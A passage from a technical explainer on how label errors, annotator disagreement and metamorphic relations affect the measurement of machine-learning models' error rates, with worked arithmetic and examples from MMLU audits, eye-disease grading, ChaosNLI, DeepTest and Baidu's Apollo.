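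The 42% includes changes to problem statements and evaluation procedures as well as answers. Epoch AI's changelog doesn't separate them, so the figure is not a rate of wrong answers. Because of the update, scores from before and after June 2026 are not directly comparable.

### What label errors do to a measured error rate

Consider a task with two classes. Let e be the share of inputs on which the model is wrong and h the share with a wrong label. A tester who compares outputs with labels counts an error when the model is wrong and the label is right, or when the model is right and the label is wrong. If both are wrong they must agree, because there is only one wrong answer, and the tester counts the output as correct. When the two kinds of error are independent,

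measured error = e(1 − h) + h(1 − e).

With a true model error of 2% and a label error of 5%, the measured error rate is 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 6.8%, more than three times the true rate. Correct outputs with wrong labels account for 4.9 of the 6.8 points, so most of the apparent failures are label errors.

A tester who knows h can work backwards from the measured error m:

e = (m − h) / (1 − 2h).

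For m = 6.8% and h = 5%, this again gives a model error of 2%. But if h is 4%, the same m gives a model error of 3.0%. Correcting a low error rate this way therefore requires a very good estimate of the label error.

Independent label errors don't change which of two models is expected to look better, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, but they make the difference harder to detect. With h = 5%, models with true error rates of 2% and 3% have expected measured rates of 6.8% and 7.7%, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.9 percentage points. Chance variation also grows. On 1,000 inputs, the standard deviation of the first model's measured rate rises from 0.44 to 0.80 percentage points.

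Shared errors have a different effect. Let j be the share of inputs on which the model and the label are both wrong. The measured error is then

(e − j) + (h − j) = e + h − 2j.

If a model makes exactly the mistakes that the labels contain, all three quantities are equal and the measured error is zero. The ranking of models can also reverse. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and model A, with a true error rate of 2%, makes its errors independently of them. Its measured error is 6.8%. Model B is wrong on 6% of inputs, but four of those six points fall on inputs with wrong labels. Its measured error is 6 + 5 − 8 = 3%, so a tester would choose the model that makes three times as many inference errors. (With more than two classes, an error stays hidden only if the model gives the same wrong answer as the label.)

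Models can acquire such errors from their training data. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) studied systems that choose which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. They used recent language models to relabel an old training collection and retrained three older systems on it without changing their design. The systems improved by several points, even on test sets the researchers hadn't relabelled.

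Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores responses, agreed with 78% of the preference labels their method had flagged as wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%. Its developers may have trained it on data that overlap with the benchmarks or tuned it too closely to them. They haven't released the training data, so outsiders can't check.

Correcting labels changes scores more reliably than rankings. Seven models scored about 8 to 12 percentage points higher on the corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam than on the original. On the questions whose text or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. The ranking of the seven models on the full test stayed the same, except that two models were no longer tied. When Guo rescored models on part of ImageNet-Hard, models in the top ten moved by up to two places. Label errors matter most when models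 have similar scores, which is increasingly common on tests that the best models have nearly mastered.

### When models look for the mistakes

Reviewers can save a lot of work by checking only the labels that conflict with models' answers. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a study that Liang Yue and Eric Vance released on 1 December. They gave 12 models 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong answer key, and the models' shared answer was right in 61.

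The 63 wrong keys are 1.2% of the questions. Wang and colleagues note that an earlier re-annotation of MMLU by Gema and colleagues found errors in 6.49% of the items it covered. The two figures don't count the same things, but a search based on disputes will miss any wrong key that matches the models' answers.

This selection can favour the models that an auditor consults, even if every correction is right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 two-class inputs have wrong labels, and two models are each wrong on 40 inputs. Model A repeats 20 of the wrong labels, model B repeats a different 20, and each makes its other 20 errors on correctly labelled inputs. Each model then has a measured error of 5%, which consists of 20 real errors and 30 correct answers that the labels contradict.

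Now an auditor uses model A to check the labels and corrects the 30 wrong ones that differ from its predictions. Model A's measured error falls to 2%, because its mistakes that match the other 20 wrong labels are still counted as correct. Model B's measured error rises to 6%, because the 20 wrong labels it repeated have been corrected, so those predictions now count as errors, and it is still marked wrong on the 20 labels that were not corrected. The two models are equally accurate, and their measured errors were equal before the corrections.

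Philippov and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their corrections. They sent 363 of the 4,917 test items to human review because at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disagreed with the label. Three lexicographers then changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. In one sentence about talks during "the past week", the old label defined a week as seven days starting on a Sunday, and the reviewers chose the general meaning. Because a label could change only if GPT-5.5 disagreed with it, the corrections favor similar models, and the 211 changes can't be used to estimate the error rate in the whole test.

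The lexicographers worked separately and didn't know which meaning came from the old label and which from a model. A rule fixed in advance required at least two of them to agree on any new label. The researchers also checked models from outside the group they had consulted, including one released after the selection, and found that GPT-5.5's family did not lead on the disputed items. One weakness is that the screen highlighted meanings suggested by the old label or the automatic systems, which may have drawn the lexicographers towards them.

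Zhai and colleagues followed a similar principle with Humanity's Last Exam. They treated agreement among models only as a reason to look again, and left the decision to experts. They work at Alibaba, which also develops Qwen3-Max-Thinking, one of the seven models they scored. Its score rose 8.2 points, slightly less than the average gain, so there is no sign that the corrections favoured it.

Auditors should also check a sample of cases in which the models raised no dispute. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit of a software-security benchmark in which two rounds of model review had agreed on 1,400 tasks. People who couldn't see the audit's verdicts reviewed 90 of these tasks and found two wrong verdicts, both false alarms. Adjusted for how the sample was drawn, this suggests about 12 wrong verdicts among the 1,400. Models missed much more in other audits.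 Guo had one person label images from ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, and used those answers to estimate that 10% of its labels were wrong. Two model judges found only 4.0% and missed most of the errors that the person had found.

Audit software can also be faulty. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) measured how a model's scores respond to altered questions. While fixing one bug in their program, they introduced another that reduced some measured effects to exactly zero. They noticed it only when they inspected the model's raw probabilities.

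A random sample avoids the selection problem because every label is equally likely to be checked, whether or not it matches a model's prediction. It also takes far less work than relabelling everything. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) tests sampling methods on 30,908 ReImageNet records, of which 8.09% had a wrong original label. Its methods let an auditor look at the estimated error rate after every check and stop once it is precise enough. With the better of two variants, half of the trial audits needed no more than 1,394 checks to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points at 95.5% confidence.

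## What is the right answer when people disagree?

A wrong label is easy to correct when careful people agree on a better one, but for some inputs they don't. Suppose six of ten annotators label an input A, four label it B, and the model returns B. Whether that output is an inference error depends on why the annotators disagreed and how the tester turns their labels into an expected output.

### Why annotators disagree

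Some disagreement comes from slips. *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens's (2026) survey of research on disagreement in language tasks, cites a study in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time. This may not all be carelessness, since someone torn between two answers may choose differently on different days. Collecting more labels helps with slips, as long as annotators work independently.

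If the input is unclear, collecting more labels only gives a better measurement of how people guess. Even a thousand people looking at a blurred photograph may be divided between "cat" and "dog", while a sharper photograph would resolve the disagreement.

People who see an input clearly can still disagree about the right answer if the specification is vague. Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a model that has to name the most salient object in a picture of a bucket of oranges. Better instructions would remove this disagreement. Agreement also depends on the question. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), people answered ten questions about the same set of online comments. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement ranged from 0.81 for a question about respect to 0.54 for one about status.

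Finally, people can understand everything and still reach different, defensible judgements. For example, one reader prefers a 50-word answer and another prefers a 350-word one. Instructing both to prefer short answers would make their labels agree, but the labels would then reflect only the first reader's preference.

A study of doctors gives some evidence on how much better inputs could help. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether language models' answers to health questions met written criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. For some of the questions, a separate process had recorded what kind of uncertainty they involved:

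| Uncertainty in the question | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Medical uncertainty by itself made almost no difference to how often doctors disagreed, perhaps because they can agree that a good answer should admit the uncertainty. Missing information doubled the rate of disagreement, so filling the gaps should help, but not very much, because these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most cases had two graders and no physician graded a case twice, so the data can't separate slips from stable differences of opinion.

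A 6–4 vote also doesn't show why annotators disagreed. *VariErr NLI* (2024) asked annotators to explain each label and later to judge their own and one another's explanations. If annotators rejected their own earlier reasoning, the label counted as an error, even if another annotator had found that reasoning sensible. The remaining labels counted as legitimate alternatives. The process is slow. Each annotator spent about 26 hours labelling 500 items and another 15 hours reviewing the explanations.

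### Taking a majority vote

Majority vote treats the most common answer as the expected output and any other answer as an error. It assumes that one answer is right and that most annotators find it. It also discards the size of the majority, so a 6–4 vote produces the same label as a 10–0 vote.

A small panel can also get the majority wrong. If 60% of a large population prefers A, ten randomly chosen annotators will favour A only 63% of the time, tie 20% of the time, and favour B 17% of the time. With 100 annotators, A wins about 97% of the time, but 40% of the population still prefers B.

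Some researchers drop inputs that have no majority label. In *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy*, three ophthalmologists graded each eye, and the analysis left out any eye that received three different grades. The resulting error rate doesn't cover some of the eyes that specialists found hardest to grade.

### Asking experts to settle it

In adjudication, experts review a disputed input and decide on an answer, either by discussing it or by leaving the decision to a senior colleague. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) measured the effect of discussion in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, on a five-step scale from none to the most severe form. They then discussed every photograph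 they had graded differently until all three agreed.

The consensus differed from the specialists' original majority vote on 113 images (6.2%) and gave a more severe grade on 97 of them. According to the consensus, 210 images showed moderate or worse disease. The majority vote had missed 25 of them (11.9%), and the individual specialists had missed between 18% and 26%. In the ten-annotator case, the four who chose B may have seen a lesion that the other six missed, and once they point it out, B becomes the expected output.

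Krause and colleagues also compared the consensus with the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists and had a specialist identify the reason for each of 193 differences. The most common reason was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel (69 cases). Another 39 differences were about whether a mark was real or an artefact, such as dust on the lens.

Other disagreements came from the specification. The standard definitions left unclear whether some images showed moderate or severe disease, so the specialists agreed on more precise boundaries as they worked. For a related condition, swelling at the centre of the retina, some specialists had looked for fatty deposits in an area twice as wide as the protocol required. The discussions therefore corrected labels and filled in part of the specification.

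The choice of reference standard also affected how much a new model seemed to improve on an old one. With the majority vote as the reference, the old model had a 0.952 chance of giving a higher score to an image with moderate or worse disease than to one without, and the new model had a 0.986 chance. With the consensus as the reference, the chance rose from 0.942 to 0.986.

Adjudication has its own weaknesses. The specialists discussed only images on which they had disagreed, so anything all three missed went uncorrected. A confident specialist can also persuade the others of a wrong answer. Krause and colleagues didn't have a second panel adjudicate the same images, so it's unclear how often another three specialists would have reached the same consensus. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* uses a cheaper version that refers a case to a senior specialist only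 when two optometrists disagree, so each disputed label depends on one person.

### Giving reliable annotators more weight

In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a statistical model that estimates the right answers and the annotators' reliability together. It assumes that each input has one hidden true answer and that an annotator's probability of giving any particular answer depends only on the true one. The calculation can start from majority votes. It estimates how often each annotator is right, re-estimates the answers with more weight on the reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize.

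Suppose A and B are equally likely beforehand, and the six annotators who chose A are usually right 60% of the time, while the four who chose B are right 80% of the time. If they err independently, the votes for A multiply its odds by (0.6/0.4)⁶ ≈ 11.4, and the votes for B multiply its odds by (0.8/0.2)⁴ = 256. The probability that B is right is

256 / (256 + 11.4) ≈ 96%.

If all ten annotators were right 80% of the time, the same votes would give A a 94% probability of being right. Both probabilities are surprisingly high for a 6–4 vote because the model, as Xu and Jurgens point out, attributes all disagreement to unreliable annotators and not to ambiguity in the input. If the four share a dialect and correctly read a phrase as friendly while the other six read it as an insult, the model may rate the four as unreliable and give them less weight on other inputs too. A more recent method,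 NUTMEG, estimates a separate answer for each demographic group.

### Accepting both answers

If the specification allows both A and B, the model's output is acceptable. This suits a question with several good answers, but a model that always gives the less popular one then makes no errors. Somebody also has to decide what share of annotators must support an answer. B qualifies if the minimum is 30% but not if it is 50%, and a minimum of 10% would accept one annotator's mistake.

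Ordinary votes are a poor basis for deciding which answer is right. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between asking raters for one answer and asking them for every answer they find reasonable. A 6–4 vote for A over B could come from six people who accept only A and four who accept only B, or from ten people who accept both and had to pick one. B has 40% support in the first case and 100% in the second.

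Guerdan and colleagues prove that even error-free single choices can't distinguish such cases unless the options cover every combination, for example by including "both". In their simulations, forcing raters to choose one answer often distorted which automated grader looked best more than rater error did. Asking raters for all reasonable answers is a simple change that seems well worth making before paying for more votes.

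### Keeping the full distribution

A tester can also use the split of votes, 60% A and 40% B, as the expected output. A is the best single answer, but it doesn't match the 40% of annotators who chose B.

Suppose 60% of annotators answer A and 40% answer B. A model that answers randomly in the same proportions reproduces their distribution, but it matches a randomly chosen annotator only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while a model that always answers A matches 60% of the time. It therefore makes more sense to compare the model's reported probabilities with the annotators' votes than to reward it for varying its answers. This method keeps the most information, but it also keeps the annotators' mistakes, and it can't determine whether a single output is wrong until someone sets a limit on how far the probabilities may differ from the votes.

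*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) collected distributions of human labels for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles. The dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 judgements, about 51 per image. Participants had no time limit, and the researchers removed 14 people who did badly on obvious images.

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) finds that more than 80% of the images have an uncertainty score below 0.1, which means the votes largely support the original label. Where people disagreed, the image was often hard to see. All the images are only 32 pixels wide, and Peterson and colleagues chose them partly because low resolution produces varied answers. A blurry animal is still either a cat or a dog, so a 60–40 vote reflects doubt about which it is and doesn't make both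 answers right.

Doubt about the right label can still be useful in training. Training eight types of network on the distribution of people's votes for each image, instead of a single label, raised their average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of less similar images.

People disagree about language in ways that a sharper input wouldn't settle. In natural language inference, annotators read a text and decide whether a second statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) presents ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 new labels for each of 3,113 such items, all of which had originally split five annotators 3–2. It also has 100 new labels for each of 1,532 items from a related task, in which annotators choose the likelier explanation of a story. These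 items originally had one label each. Annotators had to pass an entry test, and about one item in ten was a hidden check with an undisputed answer. Annotators who got too many of these wrong couldn't continue.

The new majority differed from the old label on 25% of items from one inference dataset, 32% from the other and 11% of the story items. The first two figures are high because the researchers chose items with close votes. The changed labels make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the two full datasets, though other labels might also have changed if more people had checked them.

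Collecting more labels can overturn the original majority, but it may not produce a clear one. One item pairs a description of a woman wearing headphones with the statement that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators called the statement definitely correct, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose "neither". Another item pairs a description of a person gliding under a huge parachute with the statement that they are falling to safety. The new annotators split exactly 50–50 on it.

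To check whether such divisions were stable, Nie and colleagues had another 100 people label 200 items from each of the three sources. They measured the distance between distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The two groups' distributions were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart on average, while the best models were 0.21 to 0.31 from the human distribution. The two groups' majority answers matched on 97% of the story items but on only 86% of items from one inference dataset, so even 100 labels don't always give a stable majority.

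The models, which date from 2020 or earlier, matched the majority on about 90% of the items with the most agreement and about 50% of those with the least. Models have improved since, but Xu and Jurgens report in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) that long written reasoning mainly helped models settle on a final answer and did less to help them match the spread of human answers.

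The five methods can give different verdicts on the same output:

| Method | Is B an error? | Main assumption | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Yes | Most annotators are right | The size of the minority |
| Adjudication | Depends on the experts | Discussion leads to the right answer | Dissent that survives the discussion |
| Reliability model | Depends on who voted for B | One true answer and independent errors | Legitimate minority readings |
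| Acceptable set | No, if B has enough support | Several answers can be right | Which answer people prefer |
| Full distribution | No verdict without a limit | The annotators represent the relevant people | A simple pass or fail |

### When people rate a model's answers

Developers often ask people which of two chatbot answers is better and train models on the results. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two collections of such comparisons. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. These figures leave out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

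The researchers then read samples of these disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair. The most common were:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |

Better instructions could settle some of these disputes, but many are differences in taste. Sorting them by cause took judgement, and the researchers agreed only moderately, with scores of 0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Still, the results make it hard to treat all disagreement as carelessness. When Zhang and colleagues trained scoring models on majority votes, the models rated one answer above the other by about as much on disputed pairs as on undisputed ones.

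### Is disagreement noise or information?

There is a good case for averaging out disagreement. Annotators contradict themselves, and the eye specialists changed many of their grades after colleagues pointed out what they had missed. Keeping every answer would preserve those mistakes. Xu and Jurgens, who are sympathetic to keeping disagreement, concede that it can mix real differences of perspective with confusion and fatigue. Collecting enough labels to describe the disagreement is also expensive. Grouping annotators by demographic traits can encourage stereotypes, and those traits often predict individual answers poorly.

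However, random mistakes can't easily explain why a second group of 100 people reproduced the ChaosNLI distributions, although a shared misunderstanding of the instructions could. Majority votes can also discard the answers of the people who know most. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which community members interpreted gang-related language differently from academic annotators. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that disagreement among experts is also not just a data-cleaning problem.

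Evidence that people and models struggle with the same inputs doesn't show whether those inputs have a single right answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares language models with one human annotator on texts where two others either agreed or disagreed. The models' agreement with that annotator was much lower on the disputed texts. The paper infers that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the text or the instructions, but people and models could also make mistakes on a text that is merely difficult.

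The better policy seems to depend on whether the answers can be checked against anything besides other people's opinions. A lesion is either in the eye or not, so a divided vote is a reason to look again, and the expected output should be what the closer look finds. No such check can show that a 350-word answer is too long. Some tasks include both kinds of question. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians agreed less about a question's difficulty than about whether an answer was correct, and the paper treats the difficulty ratings as perceptions, not properties of the question.

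For matters of judgement, the specification should define whose opinions count and how much disagreement is acceptable. If a filter removes comments that at least 50% of readers find toxic, it should leave up a comment that 40% find toxic. If the cutoff is 30%, it should remove that comment. Guerdan and colleagues call this cutoff a policy decision, and collecting more labels can't settle it. A chatbot's developer might require that at least 80% of users find an answer acceptable. If 60% of users accept only answer A and the other 40% accept only answer B, neither answer meets the requirement, and the model may do better to ask what the user meant.

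## How can a relation between outputs reveal an error?

In metamorphic testing, a tester runs a model on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be, without knowing the right output for any of them. For example, two eye specialists may disagree about whether a photograph shows moderate or severe disease but agree that a slightly brighter copy deserves the same grade, so a tester can check whether the model gives both images the same grade.

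For example, a tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 can still check a program that calculates sines by using the identity sin(π − x) = sin x. The program should return the same number for 1.234 and π − 1.234, apart from rounding. If it returns 0.9438 for one and 0.9348 for the other, at least one result is wrong.

### Getting more out of a test that passed

Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed the method in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998). They noticed that testers study the tests that fail and ignore the ones that pass, although a program that passes may still contain faults. They suggested deriving new tests from the old ones, and chose the name because the new tests evolve from the old.

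One of their examples is a faulty program for solving sets of equations such as

x + 2y + 3z = 1,

2x + 2y + 3z = 1,

3x + 3y + 3z = 1.

The program returns x = 0, y = 0, z = 1/3, which is correct, so substituting these values back into the equations reveals no error. Swapping the second and third equations can't change the solution, but after the swap the program reports that no solution exists. The cause is a bug in how it chooses which equation to work with at each step.

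Another example is a program that finds the shortest route through a network. In a large network, whether a route is the shortest is hard to check. But if every link has the same length in both directions, the shortest route back must be as long as the shortest route out. For any stop along the route, the shortest distance from the start to the stop plus the shortest distance from the stop to the end must also equal the length of the whole route.

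A metamorphic relation has the form "if the inputs are related like this, the outputs must be related like that". Terragni writes it as Rᵢ ⇒ Rₒ, an input relation that implies an output relation. Let f* be the intended function, which gives the right output for every input. The relation is sound if, for all inputs x₁ and x₂ within the operating conditions,

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f*(x₁), f*(x₂)).

For the sine program, Rᵢ is x₂ = π − x₁ and Rₒ is "the outputs are equal". *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general definition that covers any number of inputs and lets a tester use one output to construct the next input. The route example requires this because the tester needs the route before cutting it.

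Zheng and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a model that labels film reviews as positive, neutral or negative. The tester starts with a source input, "The movie is good", and replaces one word to make a follow-up input, "The movie is excellent". The tester runs the model on both sentences and compares the labels. If they differ, the pair violates the relation. Software can do all of this, so the tester can apply one relation to as many reviews as they can collect, without anyone labelling them.

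### What a violation proves

Suppose the relation is sound. If both outputs are right, they equal f*(x₁) and f*(x₂), so they satisfy Rₒ. So if the outputs don't satisfy Rₒ, at least one of them is an inference error.

The violation doesn't show which output is wrong. If the model classifies the "good" review as positive and the "excellent" one as neutral, a reader can see that "neutral" is wrong, but the comparison alone is equally consistent with an error on the source input. If the model's output for the source input matches a trustworthy label, the error must be in the follow-up output.

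When an input has several acceptable outputs, the argument works only if the relation holds for every combination of them. Otherwise, two acceptable outputs can violate it. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, gives the example of a model that names David Bowie's relationship to "Space Oddity". "Singer" and "author" are both right, so a model that switches between them has made no error. Partly for such reasons, only 62% of the violations the researchers checked by hand were real errors.

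The argument also gives a lower limit on the error rate. Let v be the share of pairs that violate a sound relation, eₛ the error rate on the source inputs and e_f the error rate on the follow-up inputs. Every violating pair contains at least one wrong output, so

v ≤ eₛ + e_f, and therefore (eₛ + e_f) / 2 ≥ v / 2.

For a relation between two outputs, the average error rate is at least half the violation rate. If 1,000 pairs of outputs should agree and 120 don't, at least 120 of the 2,000 outputs are wrong, or 6%. The violation rate alone can't guarantee a higher minimum, because each violating pair may contain only one error and the other pairs none. For a relation between three outputs, such as a route and its two parts, the average error rate is at least a third of the violation rate.

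This limit does not show that the model made any errors on the source inputs, because all 120 could be on the follow-up inputs. The average also gives follow-up inputs half the weight, even if they are rare in operation. If a tester derives 100 follow-up inputs from one source input, a single wrong source output can cause 100 violations. The inequality then holds only if that output is counted 100 times.

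A language model that gives two different answers to a question with one right answer has made an error, even if the answers differ only by chance. But before attributing the difference to a change in the input, a tester should measure how often the model's answers differ when the question is unchanged.

### What a passed test leaves open

A low violation rate sets no upper limit on the error rate. With two classes and a relation that requires equal outputs, a pair violates the relation exactly when one of its outputs is right and the other wrong. If b is the share of pairs on which the model is wrong both times,

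v = eₛ + e_f − 2b.

A model can be wrong on 10% of the source inputs and still have a violation rate of zero, if it gives every follow-up the same label as its source. For example, a pet classifier that labels a fox as a dog will probably do the same when the photograph is brightened.

Faulty conventional programs can pass in the same way. In *Retromorphic Testing*, Yu, Mang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a program that computes the discrete Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. A typing mistake halves one of the constants in the formula. For the signal 1, 0, 1, 0 the program should return 2, 0, 2, 0, but it returns 2, 1, 0, 0 (after cutting off decimals). According to one relation, adding 1 to the first number of the signal must add 1 to every number in the output. The program then returns 3, 2, 1, 1, so it passes. It could not have failed, because the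 formula multiplies the first number of the signal by e⁰ = 1, whatever the constant is. A relation whose result depended on the constant might have exposed the mistake. The researchers ran the inverse calculation on the faulty output and got 0.75, 0.68, 0.5, 0.32 instead of the original signal.

### Kinds of relation

Most relations fall into four groups, according to what they require of the outputs:

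| Requirement | Task | Change to the input | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same output | Judging whether a review is positive | Replace "good" with "excellent" | The label stays the same |
| Different output | Naming the relation between two people in a sentence | Change "Ann employs Ben" to "Ben employs Ann" | Ann changes from employer to employee |
| Ordered outputs | Choosing a car's speed | Turn day into night | The speed falls |
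| Combined outputs | Counting people in a photograph | Cut the photograph in two without cutting through anyone | The two counts add up to the original count |

Same-output relations are the easiest to write, but a model that always gives the same answer satisfies all of them. A relation that requires a different output catches such a model. Many of these relations also specify how the output must change. *DeepRoad* (2018) expresses this as p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i)), where p is the program, i the input, f_I the change to the input and f_O the matching change to the output. The identity sin(−x) = −sin x has this form. Similarly, mirroring a picture of an empty, symmetrical road should reverse a driving network's steering angle. But where cars keep right, the mirrored picture shows the car on the wrong side of the road, so the reversed angle may not be correct.

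Ordered relations suit tasks where people know the direction of a change but not its size. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) requires a car to slow down when day turns to night. Similarly, if a search returns 1,671 hotels in Sydney, nobody may know whether the list is complete, but adding a price limit should return only hotels already on it.

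The 2025 driving tests also include a same-output relation: when a car is steering to avoid an obstacle, adding other road users should leave its steering unchanged. This is sound only if the tester restricts where they are placed, for example to the far pavement, because the car would need to steer differently if one of them were standing where it was about to go.

### Relations with a tolerance

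Equality is too strict for a network that returns a steering angle, because a car can follow a lane safely at slightly different angles. A natural change is to allow a difference of up to τ between the source and follow-up outputs. The size of τ determines what a violation proves. Suppose an angle is acceptable if it is within t of the ideal, and the change to the picture moves the ideal by at most s. Two acceptable outputs can then lie on opposite sides of the ideal and differ by as much as

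2t + s.

With t = 2° and s = 1°, only a difference of more than 5° proves that one of the angles is unacceptable. A tester who sets τ at 3° will catch more errors but will also report some pairs in which both angles are acceptable. No choice of τ will catch a network that is 10° off in the same direction in both pictures.

For classifiers, a tester can instead require a certain share of pairs to agree, as the prediction-preservation requirement does for image changes that people tolerate. The test can then pass even if a few pairs disagree by chance, but a single violation no longer counts as a failure.

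### DeepTest's steering angles

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) made the method well known for neural networks. The three networks it tested, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, came from a public competition run by the online school Udacity and could steer but not brake or accelerate. Although the study is now dated, it is still a good example of how much depends on the tolerance.

DeepTest alters pictures from a car's camera in nine ways. It changes the brightness or contrast, blurs the picture, shifts, enlarges, shears or rotates it, or adds fog or rain. It also combines these changes, searching for combinations that activate parts of the network that earlier pictures had left inactive. The correct steering angle should hardly change for small alterations, so Tian and colleagues began with the relation that the angles before and after must be identical. They then loosened it to

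(θ̂ᵢ − θₜᵢ)² ≤ λ · MSE_orig.

Here θ̂ᵢ is the angle that a human driver recorded for picture i, and θₜᵢ is the network's angle for the altered picture. MSE_orig is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered pictures, and the tester chooses λ. With λ = 5, DeepTest reports an altered picture if the network's squared error on it is more than five times MSE_orig.

This formula compares the new output with the human label for the old picture rather than with the network's output for that picture. It therefore saves the work of labelling altered pictures, but it can't be used on unlabelled recordings. It can also flag a network whose output was already badly wrong without the fog.

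Tying the tolerance to the network's own error allows less accurate networks larger deviations. The angles run from −1 to 1, where 1 stands for 25°. Taken at face value, Rambo's mean squared error of 0.05 allows a deviation of √(5 × 0.05) = 0.5, or 12.5°. Epoch's error of 0.10 allows about 17.7°. The same deviation can therefore count as an error for Rambo but not for Epoch, even with the same car and road. A tolerance derived from lane width would avoid this.

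The choice of λ changed the number of reports enormously:

| λ | Simple changes | Fog | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 |

Tian and colleagues chose λ = 5, which, together with 820 reports from the search for combinations, gave 6,339 reported errors. They reviewed these and judged 130 to be false alarms. Almost two thirds of the reports (4,112) came from the Rambo model in fog, so the total may reflect a few weaknesses that the test found repeatedly.

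The figures for simple changes also depend on a filter. Rotating a picture by 30° may change the correct steering angle, so Tian and colleagues left out any change that raised a network's mean squared error by more than a set amount (0.03 in the table). This removes unsuitable changes, but also changes that the network handles badly in general. If blur made every predicted steering angle wrong, the filter would discard blur and the table would show no errors for it. The filter did not apply to fog and rain, which is one reason their totals are so much higher.

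The reports were useful for repairing Epoch. After Tian and colleagues retrained it with some of the foggy and rainy pictures, its mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on other foggy pictures and from 0.13 to 0.07 on rainy ones. Its error on the original pictures also fell slightly.

### Points that should not matter

In 2018 researchers applied an ordered relation to Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. The test needed no labels, though it is too old to show how good Apollo is now. Apollo used a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. The software first discarded points outside the drivable area, and a neural network then looked for cars, pedestrians and other obstacles among the rest.

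The researchers took a point cloud A and scattered a few random points outside the drivable area to make A′. If O and O′ are the obstacles that the software finds in each, the relation is

O ⊆ O′.

A speck of dust far from the road must not make the system miss a pedestrian it would otherwise detect. For simplicity, the test compared only the number of obstacles detected without the speck (O) and with it (O′), and counted a violation when O contained more than O′. This is more lenient than the full relation, because the count stays the same if the system misses a pedestrian but also detects a car that isn't there.

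They tested 1,000 pairs for each number of added points. Ten extra points caused violations in 2.7% of pairs, 100 points in 12.1% and 1,000 points in 33.5%. The original clouds normally had more than 100,000 points. In one case, ten extra points made the software stop detecting a pedestrian on the road. Baidu's team confirmed the problem and suggested training the network on altered data.

By the half-violation rule, the 33.5% means that at least 16.75% of the 2,000 outputs in that series contained an error. Some of the errors could have been in the source outputs, because an obstacle that disappeared may never have existed. An error also doesn't necessarily mean that a car would have hit someone, because the test left out the stage that tracks obstacles over time, which might have retained a pedestrian detected earlier.

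### Driving tests in 2025 and 2026

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) examined how well such comparisons predict what a car does on the road. They used 72 ways of altering camera images and lidar point clouds. They first applied these alterations to a recording and compared each output with the output for the unaltered data. Then they fed altered data to the software while it drove a Volkswagen Passat at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars.

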